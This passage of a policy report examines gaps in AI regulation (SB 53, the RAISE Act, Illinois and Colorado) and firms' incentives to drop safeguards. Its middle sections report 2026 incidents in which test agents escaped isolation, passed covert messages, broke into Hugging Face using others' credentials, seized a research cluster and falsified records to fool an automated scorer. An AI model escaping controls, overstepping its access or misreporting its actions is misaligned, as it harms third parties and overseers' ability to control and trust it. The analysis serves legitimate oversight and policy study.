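- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

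Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, breaks into a bank's network and causes $200 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. Because the damage is below $1 billion, the developer has to report the event only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes. If a thief copied a model's weights and sold them, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was later injured. The law's whistleblower chapter also counts property damage from such a theft, so the narrower wording in the reporting rules looks deliberate.

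The law also excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in similar form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law preempts it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. The penalty covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report a critical incident within 15 days, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to report. The public may also learn little from the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office will instead publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027.

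### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act and its amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. Accounts of its signing give different dates because Governor Kathy Hochul signed two bills. AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) dates the first signature to 19 December 2025 and the second to 27 March 2026. Hochul signed the original bill after lawmakers agreed to amend it, a common procedure in New York that lets a governor change a bill without vetoing it.

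The amendments brought the Act close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection. It still requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore fill in some details without new legislation.

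Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues date the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins (2026) gives 7 July. The audit and framework duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to Particle News. Under the September accord, both companies have since promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, so their audits will rest on a voluntary commitment until the Illinois requirement begins a year later.

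An AI law with a set start date may still be replaced before it takes effect, as Colorado's was. In May 2024 the state passed a broad law requiring reasonable care from companies that build or use high-risk AI. The legislature first postponed its start from February to June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law is weaker. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, but keeps duties on disclosure and record-keeping. It starts on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after the original passed, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

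The other state laws face a similar risk. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal rule, so the order does not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Developers must still plan for the January dates, though Congress or a court could remove them.

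### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, and adds safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a company that ignores these duties now risks little. Even the eventual maximum fine of 30 million won is trivial for a frontier developer.

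### A frontier developer's duties in December 2026

The table sorts the duties of a large developer that sells a new frontier model in both the EU and the United States.

| Duty | Status | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Enforceable | EU |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Enforceable | California |
| Report serious incidents | Enforceable, but with a narrow definition in California | EU, California |
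| Report incidents within 72 hours | Dormant until January 2027 | New York |
| Meet the rules for high-risk uses | Dormant until December 2027 or August 2028 | EU |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | Dormant until January 2028 | Illinois |
| Report training runs and safety tests to the US government | Does not exist since January 2025 | – |
| Get a government licence before release | Does not exist | – |
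| Pause training whenever safeguards fall behind | Does not exist as a general rule | – |

EU law comes closest to a duty to pause. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. No US state law in force gives any authority an equivalent power.

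## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 reveal about the gap?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but a state official told legislators that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The public learned of it because the two companies chose to disclose it. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acted without permission in other cases that have since come to light, and SB 53 did not cover those either. This was mainly a coverage gap, since the law applied to the companies but its definitions did not include these incidents.

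### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents that it meant to keep offline and apart from one another. The agents found ways to communicate and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face and copied some private data, mainly to try to cheat on the test.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to know what the models could do. Its staff had seen warning signs for more than six weeks before the break-in. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

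| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July alert remain unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in the research network | On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
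| 5 July | A new alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of an internal software server | OpenAI takes the server offline, tightens access and resumes its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert flags unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI stops the test and, a day later, links it to Hugging Face |

The staff who investigated the June alert had worked out that agents were leaving each other messages. The leaders in charge of incident response did not learn this before the tests restarted, and the agents were online again within a day. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

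Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had seen the same credentials in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

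The public learned of the attack five days after it began and of OpenAI's part in it after ten days, which is fast for corporate disclosure. But the victim found the intrusion first, and the victim's records helped OpenAI establish that its own agents were behind it.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Two California State Assembly committees held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, speaking for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" and that the companies' disclosures had been voluntary, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not go through the law's definitions one by one. The table compares those definitions with what is known about the incident.

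| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights, causing death or injury | No reported injuries | No |
| Catastrophic harm (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) | No reported injuries, and no reported damage near that sum | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but there were no reported injuries | No |
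| Deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified records of their own actions | Arguable |

The deception definition is the only one that requires neither an injury nor a billion dollars of damage. People describing the law often leave it out. For example, the California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions only death, injury and damage above $1 billion.

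The California statute excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test measured hacking, not deception, so the exclusion probably does not settle the matter.

OpenAI would have better arguments on the rest of the definition. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, and outside investigators found no sign that they were trying to fool staff. A regulator could reply that the scorer was part of how OpenAI monitored its models, but would still have to show a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is therefore sound on three of the definitions but open to challenge on the fourth. He stated this conclusion sixteen days before the investigators published their evidence about the falsified records.

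The emergency office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, since a regulator for catastrophic AI risk would have little reason to be involved if, for example, criminals stole a company's payroll data. But the critics were asking about something much rarer, an AI system that attacks another company without anyone telling it to. Snow himself had stressed this difference at the hearing, pointing out that no human had directed the intrusions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said the thresholds left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. Snow replied that his office was still evaluating the thresholds.

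A duty to report would not have made this break-in public sooner. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The report could also have been very short, because the law requires only the date, a brief description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. The duty matters more when a company would prefer not to disclose an incident.

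Other parts of SB 53 may still apply. OpenAI has to follow a safety framework, which must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get round oversight. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack and could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke its framework.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

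Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records, though all the falsification the investigators found was small in scale.

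OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This left out the warnings in May and the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster. Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last of these. The parties agreed to leave out the following:

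- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its remedies

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published analysis, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment. OpenAI twice invited them back for more time and data, extending the planned two days to six, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

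The investigators also had too much data to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them. The figures for agents and messages are estimates, though errors of a few per cent would not change the conclusions.

OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, said the company did not want to "mark our own homework". It largely kept to that on the agents' behaviour, but not on its own conduct, since it alone is reviewing how staff handled the alerts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. In Bovens's terms, the investigators were a forum that could question OpenAI, but only on subjects it had accepted, and they could not impose consequences. Members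 of Congress also demanded records from the company, with little success.

### The other incidents

The table lists the agent incidents that became public between July and September 2026, with the delay wherever both dates are known.

| Company | Incident | Date of event | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents leave each other messages during training | From 12 May | Early August | About 12 weeks |
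| OpenAI | Agents create a Hugging Face repository using other people's exposed credentials | 26 May | By 26 August | Up to 92 days |
| OpenAI | Agents hijack a German website | May | September at the earliest, by Reuters | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI | Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days |
| OpenAI | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | Early August | About 2½ weeks |
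| OpenAI | An unreleased model escapes its test environment and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | Not stated | 20 July | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | Not stated | 30 July | Unknown |
| Meta | An AI system gains access to another business's systems | Not stated | By 10 August | Unknown |

OpenAI made the early August disclosures in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. It has found no evidence that the repository its agents created in May was connected to the July attack. But the disclosures mean that its agents had used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into the platform.

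The longest known delays in disclosure are for events in May. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The May events had no such publicity, and reporters broke the news of the German case.

Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed until after OpenAI's announcement, when Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own hacking tests and found three cases. Kyla Guru of Anthropic explained at the hearing that an outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude was told in its instructions that it was offline. The three affected organisations had names very similar to those of the practice targets. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement, but the incidents could have happened much earlier.

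### Would SB 1047 have covered the hack?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He had an interest in saying so because he was running for Congress on his AI record, but the bill's text makes his view reasonable.

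The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The incident only had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways, two of which fit the facts well. One was a model acting on its own in a way no user had asked for, and the other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Unlike the deception clause in SB 53, neither required the model to have deceived anyone.

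The main doubt concerns "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or something of comparable gravity. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one software company, with limited data taken, did not demonstrably raise the risk of harm that severe. But it had described the event as a "warning shot" for the world, which would have made that argument harder to defend. The bill also covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The research model probably qualified, since OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

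Several of the bill's strongest provisions would not have helped, because they exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was conducting an evaluation. These provisions would have banned the use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a safety assessment before use. To apply them, the attorney general would have had to argue that running the model with so few safeguards was unreasonable. The duties to protect a model against misuse, to be able to shut it down, to take reasonable care and to report had no such exemption.

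The reporting deadline would have depended on which discovery started the reporting period. If the takeover of the software server on 5 July counted as a safety incident, OpenAI would have had until 8 July to report it, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If only the attack counted, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement. An early report might have led the attorney general to ask why the tests had resumed, but it would not have stopped the agents unless someone acted on it within three days.

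Calvin put more weight on the bill's annual audits, which would have started in 2026. An auditor would have seen unredacted documents and checked compliance with all the safety duties, so OpenAI could not have excluded its safeguards from the review. However, the first audit might not have happened by July. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an order against the company, while SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine for a first offence was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

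Newsom had objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic's three incidents partly support his objection, because one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report critical incidents with such models, and SB 1047 would not have covered them either if they fell below its thresholds.

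SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack, and might have exposed the weak test environment earlier. The claim that it would have prevented the attack is much weaker, because an auditor or official would have had to find the problem and make OpenAI fix it in time.

### Missing rules, stronger agents or better disclosure?

The lack of suitable rules explains why no state official received a mandatory report, and why OpenAI could decide which questions outsiders examined. It explains the attack itself less well, because a reporting duty starts only after a company has discovered an incident. There is also no evidence that the weakened promises to pause development played a part, since OpenAI was running the kind of danger test that safety frameworks call for. Its voluntary containment and monitoring safeguards were still in place but did not work. A binding rule on how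 to isolate dangerous tests might have helped, but neither SB 53 nor the vetoed bill set detailed standards for this. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

The agents' growing ability explains more, because a less capable model under the same rules would probably have failed the test without harming anyone. Guru told the hearing that two years earlier Anthropic's models had scored close to zero on its hacking tests, and that by April 2026 one of them could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. OpenAI had also trained its research model to be persistent, then gave it tasks it could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. There were also many chances for something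 to go wrong, because the company launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days.

Better disclosure accounts for much of the apparent wave of incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all revealed cases within about three weeks, but the known events go back to May, and Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Its search found roughly two incidents per 100,000 test logs, but without a comparable figure for 2025, it is unclear whether such events are becoming more common. KQED pointed out in July that Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had revealed no similar events, which did not mean that they had had none.

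## Why would a firm drop a safeguard before the law requires it?

A firm may drop a safeguard early because part of the safeguard's value was in making a stricter law less likely. Once legislators pass or abandon the law, that benefit is gone, and the remaining benefits may not cover the cost. The safeguard is even harder to justify if competitors work without it.

### Self-regulation to forestall a law

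Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treated politics like a market, which people who want a law enter through the effort of organising and lobbying. An established company can keep a competitor out by making entry less rewarding, and firms that fear a law can do the same by adopting enough restraint of their own that campaigners have little left to gain. This restraint can be weaker than the law it prevents. In the data they examined, firms released less toxic material when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew.

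Innes and Sam (2008) mention other motives: avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts, having fewer inspections, and encouraging tighter standards that would cost rivals more. Some motives last longer than others. Customers can still sue or boycott a firm after a bill has died, but the firm cannot forestall a law that has already passed.

### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard, such as a team of outside testers, costs a firm $10 million a year and saves it $6 million a year in expected liability and lost reputation. The safeguard also makes a law that would cost the firm $50 million 10 percentage points less likely, which is worth 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million. The benefits total $11 million, more than the $10 million cost, so the firm keeps the safeguard.

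Once it is settled whether the law will pass, the firm loses the benefit worth 5. The remaining benefit of 6 is less than the safeguard's cost of 10, so the firm drops the safeguard unless complying early with the new law saves it at least 4 a year. The table adds some variations.

| Situation | Liability and reputation | Forestalling | Early compliance | Total benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
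| Law undecided | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 10 | Keep |
| Law undecided, rivals have no safeguard | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 13 | Drop |
| Bill defeated | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | Drop |
| Law passed, starts in two years | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | Just worth keeping |
| Same law, postponed by two more years | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | Drop |

In the last two rows, a firm that disbands its testing team now would have to spend 8 to rebuild it later. Keeping the team saves that 8, which is worth 4 a year over a two-year wait but only 2 a year over a four-year wait. A postponement can therefore cause a withdrawal gap as well as a delay gap. If the bill is defeated, the firm has even less reason to keep the safeguard, because it has no future duty to prepare for.

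The firm may drop the safeguard while the legislature is still debating the bill. The safeguard's other benefits fall short of its cost by 4, so it is worth keeping only if it cuts the chance of the law passing by at least 8 percentage points (4 ÷ 50). If the bill becomes so likely to pass that the safeguard can cut that chance by only 5 points, its total benefits fall to 8.5, which is less than its cost, and the firm drops it.

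Competition can have the same effect at any stage. In the second row, rivals skip the tests, release their products sooner and take 3 a year in business from the careful firm. They also make forestalling less effective, since an accident at one careless company can lead to a law that covers all of them. Even without careless rivals, each firm would prefer the others to pay for forestalling. If five similar firms must act together to cut the chance of the law by 10 points, each contributes 2 points, worth only 1 to itself. Each then compares 7 with 10 and drops the safeguard. Joint commitments are one way around this problem, if the firms keep them.

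### How bridging mechanisms change the numbers

After the law's fate is settled, a bridging mechanism has to make up the shortfall of 4. The amounts below are invented, and each row starts from a comparison of 6 with 10.

| Mechanism | Number that changes | New comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Interim incident reports | Liability and reputation rise from 6 to 8, because more failures become known | 8 against 10: drop |
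| Clear liability for harm during the gap | Liability and reputation rise from 6 to 11 | 11 against 10: keep |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | A fine of 20 with a 25% chance of enforcement adds 5 | 11 against 10: keep |
| Temporary permission to sell, on condition that the safeguard stays | The profit at risk adds 20 | 26 against 10: keep |
| Credit for early compliance | Early compliance rises from 0 to 4 | 10 against 10: just worth keeping |
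| Publicly funded testing facility | The safeguard's cost falls from 10 to 7 | 6 against 7: drop |

Different amounts would change the results, so the table does not rank the mechanisms, but it does suggest that some work better together. Neither the reports nor the testing facility is enough alone, but with both, the firm compares 8 with 7 and keeps the safeguard. A mechanism that binds every competitor has the further advantage of removing the 3 that a careful firm would lose to careless ones.

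Making promises enforceable may discourage firms from making them. In the example, the safeguard earns the firm 1 a year while the law is undecided and loses it 4 a year once the law is decided, until it applies. A firm that could not withdraw would make the promise only if it expected the undecided period to last at least four times as long as the wait for the law to apply.

### What firms do before a rule reaches them

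Researchers have tested whether landowners, truck buyers, power plants and fishing fleets do more of something when they expect it to be restricted. This is closely related to a firm dropping a voluntary safeguard before the law requires it, but the researchers did not observe any firm doing that.

In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pines. American law forbids landowners to damage habitat the bird occupies but lets them cut down suitable forest before it arrives. Protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. Lueck and Michael followed 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 and counted the woodpecker colonies near each one. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut if there were no colonies within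 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. By their estimate, the extra cutting removed enough forest for 25 to 76 colonies.

The effect was modest and was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles. The law had also been in force for years, so owners were cutting to keep it from applying to their land rather than to beat a start date. In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then the government had softened the rules. A 1992 draft manual halved the old forest an owner had to keep for each colony, and from 1995 owners who protected their existing birds could avoid further restrictions. These changes gave owners less reason to cut early, which may explain why early cutting became harder to detect.

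The start date is clearer in the truck market, where the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from new diesel trucks in 2007. The agency expected the change to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck at first, while industry analysts and manufacturers predicted $7,000 to $10,000. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017) used monthly sales from 1991 to 2015 to predict how many trucks buyers would have bought without the new standard, given the economy, the oil price and the season. Buyers bought about 4,000 to 4,450 more trucks than predicted in each of the seven months before the standard took effect, against average monthly sales of 14,367. Sales then fell short by a similar amount for seven months. Buyers had brought their purchases forward by a few months, and the total number of trucks sold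 hardly changed.

Other studies disagree about how common this is. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier standard. But the consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around four standards, including the one in 2007, and generally found no support for early buying in its models of production and sales. The disagreement is partly about method. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected light vehicles as a comparison because oil prices and economic growth affect their sales differently from heavy truck sales, but without a comparison group they could have mistaken another market change for early buying. A rush before the 2007 standard seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

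Fishing fleets reacted much more strongly. Kiribati, a Pacific island nation, closed a marine reserve the size of California to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. The public had known for about 16 months that a full closure was possible. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite data to compare fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other islands, where the trend had been almost identical. Fishing in the future reserve rose by 130% relative to the other waters, and the extra catch cancelled out the first year and a half of the ban. No fleet owned the fish, so a captain who held back would have left them for others to catch. AI developers make a similar argument when they say that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead.

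### The coal plants that did not rush

*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested the prediction on American coal and found less support for it. A November 1990 law limited emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from the dirtiest power plants starting in January 1995. Mine owners who expected lower sales after that date had a reason to sell more coal beforehand, especially high-sulphur coal. The prediction was therefore that the price would fall and the plants would burn more coal, and dirtier coal, until the limit applied.

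Only the price changed as predicted. Coal sold for immediate delivery became about 9% cheaper, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by roughly 40%. But the affected plants did not increase their overall coal use compared with other plants in the same states, and from 1991 they bought cleaner coal on the open market. The exception was affected plants that bought more than 40% of their coal without long-term contracts, which increased their purchases by roughly 14% to 17% compared with the other affected plants.

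Di Maria and colleagues suggest that most plants could not have rushed to burn more coal. Their contracts fixed how much coal they bought, many plants were already running near full capacity, and four years was too short to justify expanding an old plant. AI developers are probably more flexible, because releasing a model early is much easier than expanding a power plant.

Some states also made plants submit a compliance plan for approval before the limit applied. Affected plants in those states reduced the sulphur in their coal more than affected plants elsewhere did. States that required plans may have been stricter in other ways, which could account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that regulators can influence firms' behaviour before a rule takes effect by asking them to show how they will comply.

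### Why some firms comply early

British soft-drink makers had two years' notice of a tax on sugar, and many used it to change their recipes. The government announced the tax in March 2016 and applied it from April 2018. Manufacturers initially paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 24 pence on those with more than 8 grams, and nothing on drinks below 5 grams. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, analysed 209,637 observations of drinks on supermarket websites. They found that by February 2019 the share of drinks above the 5-gram threshold was 33.8 percentage points lower than earlier trends implied. There was little sign of a similar effect among fruit juices and milk drinks, which were exempt.

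That figure includes ten months after the tax began, so it does not measure early compliance alone. But company announcements show that many started early. According to *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages*, only the supermarkets Tesco and Asda had announced plans to cut sugar gradually before the government announced the tax. Many other companies announced new recipes during the two years they then had to prepare.

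A truck bought before a new standard takes effect stays exempt for its whole working life, so firms gain by buying early. Selling sugary drinks before a sugar tax begins doesn't reduce the tax on later sales, so the manufacturer may as well start on a new recipe. Lawmakers can therefore encourage or discourage a rush to beat the deadline by deciding how to treat existing products. The EU's rules for high-risk AI resemble the truck standard because systems already on sale when the duties begin are largely exempt. Its rules for general-purpose models are closer to the sugar tax because older models must also comply by August 2027.

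In their summary of the truck study, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in a standard or giving credit for early compliance. Either would make the deadline less abrupt, so buyers would gain less by acting just before it.

A firm can have other reasons to adopt a safeguard early. Spreading the work over several years avoids a rush to hire scarce specialists, and a working safety programme may win customers such as banks and hospitals. A firm that already has a safeguard can also show lawmakers how it works and ask them to require it of everyone, so that its rivals have to pay for it too. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had several of these reasons when they backed the annual audits in Illinois and then promised to hire auditors a year before the law requires it.

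### How well the theory fits the AI companies

Competition, the 3 in the worked example, is the explanation that best fits the companies' stated reasons. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their promises depend on what rivals do. Anthropic also complained that regulation was too weak, which fits the theory in two ways. First, if no legislature was likely to require pauses, promising one could not forestall such a law. Second, a law that bound every developer would have removed the disadvantage of pausing alone, which is closer to the argument Anthropic made.

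The example doesn't account for Holden Karnofsky's explanation of Anthropic's change, which is that the old policy discouraged the company from finding dangerous abilities in its models. A safeguard that discourages accurate testing may be much less useful than its designers intended, and a company could reasonably replace it regardless of what legislators were doing.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not give forestalling as a reason for their changes, but a company with that motive would have little reason to admit it. The dates are consistent with forestalling. Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened their promises in the months after President Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025. Anthropic dropped its promise less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect without requiring a pause. But the theory predicts weaker safeguards whether a law is dropped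 or passed, so almost any date would have fit.

The September accord poses the same difficulty. Six companies made new promises after AI agents broke into outside systems, when new legislation probably looked more likely. The companies could have been trying to forestall a law, or they could simply have been alarmed by the break-ins.

Lueck and Michael could compare more than a thousand plots at different distances from the woodpeckers. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, they face mostly the same laws, and they changed their promises while competition was also growing. Internal records of what the companies expected legislators to do would be much better evidence than the dates.

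## What happened when voluntary oversight ended before the law replaced it?

When voluntary oversight ended before a law replaced it, the clearest effect was that outsiders learned less. Reports of child sexual abuse in the EU fell by 58% after Facebook stopped scanning messages in December 2020, and Twitter stopped reporting on its work against disinformation when it left an EU code in May 2023. Neither case shows that the underlying harm rose as a result. American auditing went without its oversight board for about a year from spring 2002, but the accounting scandals that broke during that time came mostly from earlier conduct.

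### Scanning messages for child abuse

Some email and messaging companies voluntarily check what their users send for images of child sexual abuse. A common method is hash matching, in which software turns an image into a digital signature, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that a child-protection organisation has verified. Other software looks for new images or messages in which an adult seems to be grooming a child. American companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that makes the reports available to police around the world.

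EU privacy law stopped Facebook's checks almost by accident. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but for years did not cover messaging apps or web-based email. In December 2018 the EU passed a telecoms law that widened the definition of a communications service, bringing both under the directive from 21 December 2020. From that day, companies could no longer rely on general data protection law to justify voluntary scanning, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). Lawmakers had two years to prepare an exemption. A parliamentary committee approved one on 7 December 2020, but the EU institutions had not agreed on it when they stopped negotiating for the year.

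The companies reacted differently to the law. Facebook switched off its detection tools and argued that the volume of private messages on its service left it no option, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Child abuse detection scaled down in face of EU privacy rules* (2020). Microsoft made no changes, and Google, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo also promised publicly to continue detection. Facebook's decision mattered most because the company had sent about 20 million of the nearly 22 million reports that NCMEC received worldwide in 2020.

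NCMEC (2022) compared EU-related reports before and after the change. They fell by 46% in the first three weeks, 51% in the first six and 58% in the first 18. The annual totals show a similar break:

| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports made available to EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| Files in the EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |

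The EU's share of all reports fell from 4.81% to 1.89%. If the share had stayed the same, EU countries would have received about 1.4 million reports in 2021, some 860,000 more than they did. This estimate is crude because the share could have changed for other reasons, and NCMEC cautions that many factors affect its data. But worldwide reports were rising at the time, and the fall began as soon as the largest reporter stopped scanning, so the loss of scanning very probably caused most of the fall.

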